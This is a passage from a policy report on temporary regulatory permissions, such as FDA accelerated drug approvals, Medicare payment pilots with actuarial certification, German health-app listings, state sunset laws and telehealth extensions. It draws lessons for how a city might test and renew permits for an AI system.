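Slow decisions also expose more patients to drugs that don't work. In the data from Naci and colleagues, breast cancer indications with a survival benefit took an average of 16 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, and those without one took 36 months. Among all Medicare patients who received early access to cancer drugs in 2020, about a quarter took them for indications that later left the market. (Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over.)

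### After a failed trial

*Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) identified 18 cancer indications for which companies had failed to confirm a benefit, in two cases because they never completed the trial. By July 2021, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11 and the FDA had revoked one. The other six remained on drug labels, two of them with full approval.

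Failure usually led to withdrawal, but often slowly. The time from the announcement of bad results to withdrawal ranged from three months to almost four years, with a median of 1.6 years. These figures exclude one drug that the FDA restricted within six months but whose maker took another eight years to withdraw the indication. An FDA official told The Cancer Letter (2022) that delays can be long if a company won't withdraw voluntarily.

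The timing of withdrawals also depended on whether the FDA was actively reviewing the approvals. Six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals came in 2021. *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (Mezher, 2021) reports that four companies withdrew indications within about ten weeks after the agency began reviewing approvals with disappointing trial results. Some of those results were years old. If the approvals had lapsed automatically after a failed trial, patients would not have had to wait for the FDA to act.

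In April 2021, the FDA asked outside advisers about six accelerated approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed. The advisers voted to end two and keep four until another trial was complete. Companies later withdrew two of those four, both for the immunotherapy drug Tecentriq. The FDA converted the other two, both for Keytruda, another immunotherapy drug, to regular approval, according to its *Verified Clinical Benefit* list. The advisers had voted 10 to 1 to keep one of the withdrawn Tecentriq approvals, so even a near-unanimous vote did not reliably predict which drugs would succeed.

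Withdrawals have continued since FDORA. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA withdrew this approval on 30 September 2026, after a trial failed to show longer survival. The drug had been on the market since 2020.

A failed trial can also affect patients' treatment before a regulator acts. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research in which use of several cancer drugs fell after negative results. Doctors can read a trial and change what they prescribe. A homeowner applying to the invented city has no such adviser, so the council can't count on people avoiding a system that has failed its test.

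### Expiry dates in Europe

*Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* notes that US drugs with accelerated approval formally count as fully approved from the start. Under the European Union's similar scheme, by contrast, a conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it until it has supplied the missing evidence.

However, an annual expiry date does not guarantee strict decisions. The European Medicines Agency counted 30 conditional authorisations from 2006 to 2016, and the EU had not revoked any of them. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received one in 2014 and kept it for more than ten years, even though two later trials missed their main goals. The European Commission declined to renew it in March 2025. Officials had to decide each year whether to renew the authorisation, but they had no rule for what to do after a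 failed trial.

### Makena

Makena is a hormone injection that was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women. Just over a third of those on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those on a placebo.

The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and reported its results in 2019. In the Makena group, 11.0 per cent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent in the placebo group, and their babies were no healthier. An advisory panel voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. A second panel then voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA ended the approval in April 2023.

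The manufacturer argued that the confirmatory trial had studied the wrong women. About three-quarters of them lived outside the United States, and they had a lower risk of premature birth than the women in the first trial. The concern was reasonable, but accelerated approval had helped cause the problem. American doctors were already prescribing Makena, so few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo.

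The FDA and the manufacturer had agreed on the trial in advance, but not on what would happen if it failed. As a result, the manufacturer could keep selling the drug for four years while it disputed the result. If the approval had been due to lapse after a failure, the manufacturer would have had a strong reason to raise its concerns about the trial's participants earlier and to propose a better trial quickly.

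### Avastin for breast cancer

In February 2008, the FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer, although an advisory panel had narrowly opposed it. In the original trial, adding Avastin to chemotherapy had delayed the cancer's growth by more than five months, but patients had not lived significantly longer. Later trials found a shorter delay and again no survival benefit. The drug also caused serious side effects, including bleeding and holes in the stomach or intestines.

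A panel voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to remove the indication, but the manufacturer refused to withdraw it. At a two-day hearing in June 2011, patients said Avastin was keeping them alive and pleaded with the FDA not to take it away. The advisers still voted unanimously against the drug, and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval that November.

The patients' best argument was that an average can hide a few people who benefit greatly. But nobody had found a way to identify these people beforehand, and a patient who does well on a drug can't know how she would have done without it. The FDA could have waited for a test to identify such patients, but more women would have suffered the side effects in the meantime.

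This case shows that officials can enforce a test against strong and sympathetic opposition. But Avastin remained on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. Gyawali and colleagues found that a leading set of treatment guidelines still recommended it for this use in 2021.

In December 2017, the FDA made the opposite decision about Avastin for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and gave it full approval. The drug had again delayed the cancer's growth without extending life, and the confirmatory trial found no improvement in quality of life either. Both decisions may have been sensible, because patients with glioblastoma have fewer other treatments. But no rule set out in advance how much a lack of alternatives should count, so a company could not have predicted either decision from its trial results.

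### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Patients lack the protein dystrophin, and the therapy makes their muscles produce a shortened version of it. The FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for four- and five-year-olds who could walk, using the level of this shortened protein as a surrogate endpoint. Several of the agency's reviewers had objected, but Peter Marks, who ran its centre for biological products, overruled them.

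The results of the confirmatory trial came out four months later. Boys who received Elevidys improved by 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could stand up from the floor. In June 2024, Marks again overruled reviewers. He gave the therapy full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

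Marks relied on the secondary measures, which can be reasonable when a trial is small. But registering a primary outcome is meant to prevent people from choosing which measures to rely on after seeing the results. The FDA excused the missed endpoint and also extended the approval to older and sicker patients.

In 2024, the FDA expanded its approval of Elevidys to include patients who could not walk. In 2025, two teenagers in that group died of liver failure after receiving the therapy. The agency asked the company to stop all shipments in July, then allowed it to resume them for patients who could walk. In November, the agency removed the approval for those who could not and added its most prominent safety warning. The therapy was still on the market in July 2026, but *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports declining sales.

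Marks fits the description of a political champion, although he was a career scientist rather than a politician. He resigned from the FDA in spring 2025 after a dispute with the health secretary about vaccines, unrelated to Elevidys. His departure would have been a good test of how much the permission depended on him if the first death had not become public that same month. The later restrictions may have had more to do with the deaths than with his absence. The 2024 decision is clearer evidence, because everyone at the agency had the same trial result and one senior official's view prevailed.

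### The case for flexibility

Rare diseases provide the strongest argument for leaving officials some discretion. Suppose a drug halves the share of patients who die within a year, from 40 to 20 per cent. A trial with 30 patients in each group would detect this effect only about 40 per cent of the time. A 90 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 110 patients in each group, and the company may not be able to find that many.

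Failing a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a drug doesn't work. If half of such drugs work, a drug that fails the trial with 30 patients per group still has a 38 per cent chance of working. With 110 per group, the chance falls to 9 per cent. Many patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment would sensibly accept a 38 per cent chance. The FDA says it may keep a drug on the market after a failed trial if patients still lack alternatives and there are reasons why the trial might have missed a benefit.

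A rule that automatically revoked approval when a confirmatory trial missed its threshold would have taken a useful drug, Keytruda, away from liver cancer patients between its first and second confirmatory trials. In the first, patients lived a median of 13.9 months on the drug and 10.6 on a placebo, but the result narrowly missed the trial's strict threshold for significance. The FDA kept the approval in place, then granted full approval in January 2024 after the second trial, in Asia, found a clear survival benefit.

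If the FDA had automatically revoked all 18 approvals that Gyawali and colleagues studied, six that survived until July 2021 would have ended earlier. Two of these were Tecentriq indications that the company later withdrew anyway. The other four eventually received full approval, and at least two of them, Keytruda for liver cancer and Opdivo for melanoma, had support from successful results in other trials. A strict rule based on a single trial would therefore have led to some mistaken revocations.

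Naci and colleagues estimate that early access also gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals, including one for Opdivo in melanoma, accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. Of the 90 indications, 41 brought no gain, and four appear to have shortened lives. The extra cost to Medicare averaged about $263,000 per year of life gained, above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts often treat as good value.

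These benefits are a good argument for granting temporary permissions, but a weaker one for keeping them after a failed test. Most of the gain came from a few very effective drugs. A regulator can approve drugs early and still be strict later, as long as it makes allowances for trials that were too small to give a clear answer.

One way to do this is to define three results in advance. A clear success converts the accelerated approval to a regular one, and a clear failure ends it. If the trial is inconclusive, the company gets a fixed period to complete another, and the approval lapses if it misses the deadline. The rule could also count other trials if the company registered them before anyone saw their results. Such a rule would have protected Keytruda's approval for liver cancer, but it would not have let Makena stay on the market for four years after a large trial found no benefit.

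A company whose drug fails can also apply again with better evidence. Blenrep, a drug for multiple myeloma, left the US market in 2023 after a trial found it no better than existing treatments. According to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*, the FDA approved it again in late 2025 as part of a combination that had worked better than standard treatment.

### Differences between drugs and AI systems

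Many AI permissions need this flexibility less. The invented city's system approves hundreds of permits, and inspectors can find most breaches within months. With 400 site visits and a limit of 12 breaches, a system with a true breach rate of 2 per cent would have only about a 6 per cent chance of failing, so a failure would be strong evidence against the system. The city also has less need for a surrogate because it can inspect the finished decks. The argument from small trials would still apply to an AI system that handles rare cases, or whose worst errors are too rare to measure in a trial.

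Drugs, however, don't change after approval. A pill sold in 2030 contains the same active ingredient as the one tested in 2025, so the trial remains relevant for as long as doctors use the drug in similar patients. An AI vendor may replace its model several times a year, so it could pass the inspection with one version and sell another the following month.

A council that makes an AI permission permanent should therefore say which changes require a new test, much as the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree on plans for future changes in advance. It could also repeat the inspection every year and after each major update, and let the permission lapse if the results don't arrive. Repeating trials this often would be too slow and expensive for most drugs, since a trial often takes years, but the city would need only a few hundred site visits each time.

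## Health payment schemes with a written test for permanence

Under accelerated approval, the FDA has no written rule for how much benefit a confirmatory trial must show. In 2010, Congress created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation (CMMI) to test new ways of paying for treatment under Medicare and under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Here, Congress did specify what a pilot must achieve before officials may extend it to the whole country.

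### The actuary's certificate

A Medicare pilot is a kind of temporary permission, because the health secretary may waive many of the programme's ordinary rules while it runs. The provision known as section 1115A(c), in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, sets three conditions for expanding a pilot. The secretary must expect the expansion either to cut spending without making care worse, or to improve care without raising spending. The chief actuary of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs both programmes, must certify that the expansion would not increase net spending. The secretary must also determine that the expansion would not deny or limit anyone's benefits.

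This is a gate, because the secretary "may" expand a pilot that passes but doesn't have to. Once testing has begun, the secretary must "terminate or modify" a pilot unless the secretary and the actuary expect it to meet a similar standard. This requirement has no deadline, and even a small change to a failing pilot counts as modifying it. Nobody can challenge these decisions in court.

The statute sets no threshold for how sure the actuary must be. According to *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the actuary's staff would certify a pilot if they put the chance of savings at 90 to 95 per cent.

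That standard is hard for a small pilot to meet. Suppose a pilot cuts spending by 1 per cent, and its evaluation has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1 percentage point. If the actuary relied on the evaluation alone, the estimated saving would have to be about 1.3 per cent for 90 per cent confidence and 1.6 per cent for 95 per cent. The pilot would pass only 39 per cent of the time at 90 per cent confidence and 26 per cent of the time at 95 per cent. With nine times as many patients, the standard error would fall to a third of its size, and the pilot would pass at least 91 per cent of the time at either level.

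### Four pilots out of 70

By January 2025, CMMI had tested 70 pilots and finished 46 of them. The actuary had certified four, and CMS had expanded all four. CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications* still listed the same four in July 2026.

| Pilot | What it tried | Tested | Certified | Savings during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer Accountable Care Organization | Groups of doctors and hospitals share the savings if their patients cost less than a target | 2012–2016 | 2015 | $384 million in two years |
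| Diabetes Prevention Program | Coaching in diet and exercise | 2012–2015 | 2016 | $2,650 per participant in 15 months |
| Ambulance prior authorisation | Medicare must approve repeated non-emergency rides in advance | 2014–2020 | 2018 | About $1 billion in five years |
| Home Health Value-Based Purchasing | Higher pay for agencies that give better care at home | 2016–2020 | 2020 | $949 million in five years |

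The dates suggest that these pilots didn't depend on the support of a particular president. The ambulance and home health pilots began under President Obama, and the actuary certified them under President Trump, who had campaigned to repeal the law that created CMMI. The diabetes programme was certified under Obama and opened nationally under Trump. This is encouraging, but there are only three cases, and an administration of either party would want to save a billion dollars.

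The test has probably rejected some useful pilots. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2023) reviewed evaluations of 49 pilots and found statistically significant savings in six. The actuary never certified two of those six, one of which had saved about $300 million and the other about $30 million.

The test may also have let some pilots through by luck. If all 46 finished pilots had saved nothing, and the actuary had judged each one on a single estimate, between two and five would still have passed. The actuary considers other evidence too, and luck is unlikely to explain savings of a billion dollars. It could more plausibly explain the result of a small pilot with a short record, such as the diabetes programme.

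CMS has never expanded a pilot mainly for improving care, although the law allows this if spending doesn't rise. Most early pilots aimed chiefly to save money. Their evaluations relied on insurance claims, which record the treatment patients received but little about their experience of it. The actuary has to sign a statement about spending, but the secretary's judgement on quality has no comparable standard of proof.

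These counts can't show whether requiring a certificate led to better decisions than officials would have made without it. That would require a comparison with similar pilots that didn't need a certificate, and CMMI has none. A low pass rate could mean that the actuary stopped many bad ideas, that the standard was too strict, or that CMMI chose poor pilots.

### The cost of the search

CBO originally expected CMMI to save money. It now estimates that CMMI increased federal spending by $5.4 billion between 2011 and 2020. Running the pilots cost $7.9 billion, and they reduced spending on care by only $2.6 billion. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

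The certified pilots saved a net $2.6 billion as a group, while the rest cost $8.0 billion. The certification test therefore seems to have separated the two groups fairly well, and most of the loss came from paying for pilots that didn't work. Ten years is also a short period for judging CMMI, because a certified pilot can keep saving money long after its test. CBO expects certified pilots to save a net $6.8 billion between 2021 and 2030, which would reduce CMMI's overall net cost to $1.3 billion. It adds that CMMI might save more if it ended failing pilots sooner, which a fixed deadline would help to ensure.

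Another reason for the disappointing results is that nearly all the pilots were voluntary. Suppose Medicare offers 100 hospitals half of whatever they save against a spending target. Without the pilot, fifty of them would each have spent $1 million less than the target, and the other fifty would each have spent $1 million more. If only the first fifty join, Medicare pays $25 million in bonuses for savings it would have had anyway. Hospitals that start to lose money can also leave. GAO could check dropout rates for 18 pilots, and found that they ranged from zero to 78 per cent of participants.

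Spending targets can have the same problem as the forecast in Utah's preschool contract, because a group of doctors may beat its target even though Medicare spends no less than it otherwise would have. CBO therefore gives more weight to studies that compare a group's patients with similar patients elsewhere. The difference matters for ACO REACH, a large pilot for such groups. Fierce Healthcare's *ACO REACH participants generated nearly $1B in 2024 savings* reports that 83 per cent of the groups earned savings that year. But CMS's *ACO REACH Improves Healthcare Quality* reports that the early estimate of net savings for two of the main types of group was not statistically significant.

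Of the four certified pilots, only the home health one was compulsory, so its savings are the least likely to reflect who chose to join. CMMI plans to make more pilots compulsory. An AI permission that only enthusiastic cities or vendors take up would be as hard to judge as the voluntary pilots.

### Ways around the gate

A pilot's approach can be tested for years without a certificate because CMMI may replace the pilot with a successor, which begins a new test period. Nine of the 24 pilots running in January 2025 were successors. CMMI began testing bundled payments, a single price for all the care around an operation or illness, in 2013. It ran a revised version until 2025, but the actuary certified neither version. ACO REACH, which succeeded an earlier pilot, ends in December 2026, and a ten-year pilot called LEAD replaces it the next day.

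CMS can also move parts of a pilot into Medicare under other legal powers. In 2024, CMS told Congress that it does this "in many cases".

CMS did this with one of the two uncertified pilots that had saved money. The pilot gave small and rural groups of doctors money up front to hire staff and buy equipment. CMS made similar payments a permanent part of Medicare in 2023.

This flexibility can save a good idea that failed an overly strict test, and a successor can fix real faults. But it also lets officials postpone a verdict indefinitely. A stricter rule would limit how many successors a pilot may have before one must pass.

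The certificate also doesn't stop a new administration from ending a promising pilot before the results arrive, because an independent certifier can only block a bad pilot from becoming permanent. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, CMS announced that it would end four pilots early. One of them, Making Care Primary, had begun only in 2024, although CMS had acknowledged that primary care pilots may need longer to show savings.

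Congress' *H. R. 1* nonetheless requires the actuary, from January 2027, to certify that a state's Medicaid experiment is budget neutral before the secretary may approve or renew it. For a new experiment, the actuary will have to rely on a forecast, and the actuary's staff told GAO that their forecasts for new CMMI pilots are very uncertain.

### The diabetes programme

The diabetes pilot shows that a certifier's decision can depend heavily on what the certifier is told to count. From 2013, YMCAs offered coaching to Medicare patients at high risk of type 2 diabetes. The coaches needed only a high school diploma and about 30 hours of training. Participants who attended at least four sessions lost 4.7 per cent of their weight on average.

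The evaluators compared participants with similar patients outside the programme and found savings of $2,650 per participant over the first 15 months. But Spitalnic (2016), in *Certification of Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program*, found the comparison seriously flawed because doctors had diagnosed 38 per cent of the participants with diabetes at some point, which should have made them ineligible. Without these people, the savings fell by about half but remained statistically significant. Over the following nine months, the savings were no longer significant.

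Spitalnic, the chief actuary, therefore also modelled costs over participants' remaining lives. He assumed that about 5 per cent of people at risk develop diabetes each year, and that the programme would halve that rate at first and have less effect later. He projected a small net cost to Medicare, mainly because people who avoid diabetes may live longer and so use Medicare for more years.

Conway, a senior CMS official, had already told the actuary to leave out the cost of those extra years of life in a one-page memo, *Actuarial Certification of Prevention Models* (2016). The model assumed the same death rate for people with and without diabetes and predicted significant savings. Spitalnic certified the programme 25 days after the memo's date.

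The memo's principle is sound, since a test that penalises a health programme for keeping people alive would be perverse. But CMS adopted the rule too late, three years after the pilot began, when the first results were in and the decision was close. Although the actuary did the calculation independently and described the memo's effect openly, CMS wanted to expand the programme and had decided what the calculation would include. If CMS had written the rule in 2012, nobody could suspect that it had chosen the rule so that the programme would pass.

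CMS then shortened the programme before launching it. The original design let patients attend for life as long as they kept the weight off, but the final version lasted two years. Spitalnic (2017) checked the new version and certified it again in *Recertification of the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program Expansion*. This is a good precedent for AI permissions because the first certificate applied only to the design the actuary had examined.

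### From certificate to national programme

The programme opened nationally in April 2018. Clark (2025), in *Enrollment in Medicare's Diabetes Prevention Program Has Been 'Pathetic'*, puts the number of eligible people at 16 million. In the first six years, 9,015 took part, or about one in 1,800. Even if each had saved Medicare $2,650, the total savings would have been only $24 million.

One reason is that few organisations offered the programme. Jacobs, Romaire and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program (MDPP)* that 1,139 organisations were eligible to provide it, but only 414 had enrolled with Medicare and 357 had ever signed up a patient. The pandemic also interrupted classes. The pilot had an $11.9 million grant to hire and train coaches, while organisations in the national programme depended on payments tied to attendance and weight loss. The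 actuary had certified that the programme would not raise spending, and very low enrolment makes that condition easy to meet.

Those who did join lost 4.9 per cent of their weight on average, much as in the pilot. But this doesn't show how much the programme helped, because people who sign up for a year of classes are unusually motivated, and some would have lost weight anyway. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that this self-selection made it difficult to assess the effect on Medicare spending.

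The figures on diabetes are just as hard to interpret. Among 2,163 participants whose records the evaluators could follow, 5.9 per cent developed diabetes each year, slightly more than the 5 per cent that the actuary had assumed for people without the programme. The participants may have been at higher risk than the people behind the actuary's figure, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the classes helped. Participants who lost at least 5 per cent of their weight had a 36 per cent lower rate of diabetes than those who didn't, but this doesn't prove that the classes worked, because people who manage to lose weight may differ in other ways.

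CMS has made it easier to take part. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Changes* describes a test, running until the end of 2029, of online classes that patients can follow at any time. Patients may also report their own weight from home, but organisations still earn extra when a patient loses 5 or 9 per cent of their weight, and CMS plans to use weight loss to judge whether online classes work as well as the other classes. It would therefore be sensible to weigh a random sample of patients independently.

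### WISeR

CMMI is also testing AI under the same law. Traditional Medicare seldom requires doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required advance approval, or a review before payment, for certain procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The procedures include steroid injections for back pain and some kinds of nerve stimulation, which officials believe doctors often use without good reason. Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, according to RISE's *From pilots to paychecks*.

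Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay depends on how many requests do not lead to a paid claim. So they have a reason to refuse too much. CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But losing the payment deters wrongful denials only if patients appeal, and some will give up or pay for the treatment themselves.

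In the pilot's first months, between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denials. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports complaints from doctors and patients about errors and red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. The group's article, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), says the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Such records can establish that problems occurred, but not how often patients were worse off than they would have been without the pilot.

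The evidence on how much treatment patients received is better. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six pilot states with others. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent relative to other states, and the other targeted procedures fell by about 20 per cent. Procedures outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

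WISeR may therefore pass the spending part of the test, if the savings exceed what Medicare pays the companies. Savings could be smaller elsewhere, because CMS chose states where doctors used these procedures unusually often. The quality part is harder to judge, because Medicare saves the same amount whether it refuses an injection that would have done nothing or one that would have let a patient walk without pain. To tell these cases apart, CMS could have independent doctors review a random sample of refused requests and follow those patients for a year.

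The third condition, that expansion must not deny or limit benefits, will also be contentious. CMS can argue that WISeR only enforces existing coverage rules, as it presumably did for the ambulance pilot. But a patient who is wrongly refused treatment has lost a benefit in practice. The statute sets no threshold for wrongful refusals, so the secretary will have to decide how many are too many.

In July 2026, Senate Democrats forced a vote on ending WISeR without waiting for the evaluation, and lost along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). WISeR was still running in November. The actuary's certificate will matter only if officials want to expand the pilot, and until then WISeR's survival depends largely on who holds power.

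### Germany's health apps

Germany has a similar scheme with a deadline. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe approved health apps, known as DiGA, and the statutory health insurers pay for them. If an app looks promising but its maker can't yet prove that it helps, the federal medicines regulator can list it provisionally for 12 months. The maker must submit a plan for a comparative study before the listing begins. If the study shows a benefit, the listing becomes permanent. Otherwise, the regulator removes the app, and the maker can't get a second provisional listing.

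This comes close to a complete test, and the default favours the insurers rather than the maker. The pass mark is the weakest part, because an app can qualify by improving either patients' health or how they manage their care, and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. The regulator can also extend the trial by up to 12 more months if it expects the maker to succeed, and it has often done so.

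The insurers' national association counted 68 listed apps by the end of 2024, of which only 12 had shown a benefit when first listed. Most of the studies are randomised, but common weaknesses are that participants know whether they have the app, many drop out, and the main outcome is a questionnaire. People given a new app for anxiety may report feeling better partly because they expect to.

The price rules also give makers a reason to seek a provisional listing even if their app might fail its study. A maker can largely set its own price for the first year and must then negotiate with the insurers. According to the association, which has an interest in lower prices, makers charged an average of about €540 at first and about €225 after negotiation. An app that fails its study may therefore have earned more per patient during the trial than a successful app earns afterwards. Germany could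 reduce this incentive by paying a low price during the trial and a bonus if the app passes.

Jens Spahn, the health minister who created the scheme, left office in 2021, and his successor, from a rival party, extended it to higher-risk apps. The regulator has removed apps that failed to prove a benefit, so a deadline can work when an agency has the power to enforce it.

### Fixed and open-ended exits

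England's Cancer Drugs Fund has operated both with and without a written rule for when it stops paying for a drug. David Cameron promised the fund before the 2010 election, and it first paid for cancer drugs that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had rejected as poor value or not yet assessed. Nobody systematically collected data on how patients fared, and spending rose to about twice the original budget of £200 million a year. Taking a drug away from patients was politically difficult once the fund had started paying for it.

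The government redesigned the fund in 2016. NICE now admits a drug only if it could plausibly prove good value. The company and the health service agree on what data to collect and for how long, and NICE then reassesses the drug. If it passes, the health service funds it routinely. If it fails, new patients can no longer get it, but those already taking it can usually continue. Letting them continue makes the decision easier to enforce, because it avoids taking a drug away from patients who believe it is working.

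Most of the drugs NICE has reassessed have passed. That could mean NICE chose them well, or that it is reluctant to say no after years of funding. A company can also help its drug pass by cutting the price, since NICE judges a drug's cost relative to its health benefit. This is legitimate, because a cheaper drug is better value.

Under "coverage with evidence development", Medicare pays for a promising treatment or test only if the patient joins an approved study or registry. CMS usually sets no pass mark and no date for a final decision, so the restriction continues until it reopens the case. In 2013, for example, CMS decided to pay for brain scans that detect amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, only for patients in approved studies. It did not lift the restriction until October 2023.

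An open-ended arrangement harms different people depending on the default. When the FDA leaves an accelerated approval in place after a failed trial, patients may take a drug that doesn't work. Patients who can't reach a participating hospital may miss a test that works if Medicare keeps a study requirement after the evidence has come in.

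## Temporary permissions decided without a pass mark

Medicare's pilots and Germany's health apps had a written test for permanence. More often, officials set only an end date or a general standard such as safety, and decide later what would justify keeping the permission. US state sunset laws, Medicare's pandemic rules on telehealth, France's trial of AI on security cameras and California's permits for driverless cars all worked this way. Nobody ran a matching case with a pass mark for comparison, but some of these cases have good enough data to test a pass mark retrospectively.

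### State sunset laws

In 1976, Colorado became the first state to pass a general law setting end dates for its own agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, had refined and popularised the idea after frustrating attempts at reform. Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) reports that 36 states had such laws by 1982.

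A typical law set a date, several years ahead, on which an agency such as a barbers' licensing board would close, but it set no pass mark for staying open. Before that date, reviewers asked general questions, such as whether the public still needed the agency, and recommended keeping, changing or ending it. The Knee Regulatory Research Center notes that in Texas the agency closes automatically unless lawmakers act.

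The default mattered a great deal because killing a bill is much easier than passing one, so an agency and its allies can usually block reform. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* points out that a sunset review reverses this advantage. The agency needs a bill to pass in order to survive, and its critics can use that bill to raise complaints that a committee would normally have buried.

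States had ended 271 boards and agencies by 1982 and 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, closures fell from about 45 a year to about eight. Nationwide, states closed about 13 per cent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, and Texas closed about the same share. Most of the agencies Texas closed were minor, and many closed in the early years. Reviewers may have dealt with the easy cases first, or legislators may have lost interest.

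Most agencies may have deserved to continue, so a closure rate of 13 per cent doesn't prove that the reviews were weak. Kearney considered the changes to surviving agencies more important than the closures. In a Common Cause survey reproduced by the Alaska Legislature, two-thirds of respondents in states with sunset laws thought agencies had become more efficient and accountable. But these were the opinions of people involved, and Common Cause had promoted the laws. Legislators could document savings in at least one-sixth of the states that held reviews, but may not have been able to in many others.

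The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) describes a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 states that replied had tried a sunset process, and half of those had since dropped it. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they saved. Alabama's legislature took on so many reviews at once that it could not do them properly. Florida repealed its law in 2011, according to the Mercatus Center. Other states kept a narrower version. According to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, some states review every agency, while others cover only licensing bodies or let a board choose which agencies to examine.

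Pass marks might have made sunset reviews quicker, since reviewers could have renewed an agency that clearly passed and spent their time on the rest. But a pass mark is hard to set for a whole agency. A barbers' board that issues licences quickly may still be keeping competent people out of the trade, and a health department does hundreds of different jobs. This is less of a problem for an AI system with one narrow job, so the states' trouble with sunset reviews is only weak evidence that AI reviews would go the same way.

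The warning about empty deadlines does apply here. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 analysis of sunset legislation with the conclusion that end dates bring benefits only when they come with a serious review and the rule really lapses if nobody acts. Otherwise they become "symbolic deadlines". Medicare's telehealth rules show how that can happen.

### Medicare's telehealth extensions

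Before the pandemic, Medicare generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient was at a clinic in a rural area and the clinician's profession was on a short list. In March 2020, Congress and the health department lifted most of these limits so that patients could see a doctor from home. The new rules were to last as long as the public health emergency, but Congress has since extended them six times.

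| Date of law | New end date | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 151 days after the emergency ended | Congress ordered studies |
| December 2022 | 31 December 2024 | The main study was still six months away |
| December 2024 | 31 March 2025 | Study available, but no result tied to renewal |
| March 2025 | 30 September 2025 | As above |
| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | As above |
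| February 2026 | 31 December 2027 | As above |

In March 2022, Congress asked the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises it on Medicare, to report on telehealth by June 2023. Without waiting for the report, it then passed the second extension, which kept the rules in place for two years. The emergency was about to end, and a six-month extension would also have avoided cutting off millions of patients, while letting Congress decide after the report.

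The commission found that areas with more telehealth had slightly better access to care for some patients, slightly higher costs and little change in quality. Telehealth would probably have failed the standard that Congress wrote for Medicare's payment pilots, which requires that a change not raise spending, but it would have modestly passed a test of access. Congress never said which test mattered, so the findings could not settle whether telehealth had passed.

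Recent end dates for the telehealth rules have followed the budget calendar. Congress put the extensions into bills that fund the government, and when it failed to pass one in autumn 2025, the rules lapsed along with the funding. Medical Economics (2026) describes the shutdown, from 1 October to 12 November, as the longest in US history. The rules lapsed again for a few days after 30 January 2026, and neither lapse resulted from a decision that video appointments were a bad idea.

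The lapses did not have their full effect either. The American College of Physicians' *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* quotes Medicare officials as saying that, for the shutdown, the rules would apply "as if there hadn't been a temporary lapse". Congress also covered the January gap retroactively, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. This was fair to doctors who had kept seeing their patients. But once a legislature has restored a permission retroactively, people have less reason to believe the next deadline. Practices still had to prepare for a cut that few politicians wanted, because McDermott's *Telehealth flexibilities set to expire January 30, extension proposed* had warned clients that Medicare would return to its pre-pandemic limits if Congress did nothing.

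Congress does not make the rules permanent partly because a short extension looks cheaper in the federal budget, since budget officials count only the months it adds. Kysar's complaint about temporary tax breaks also applies here, because supporters have to ask again each time an extension runs out.

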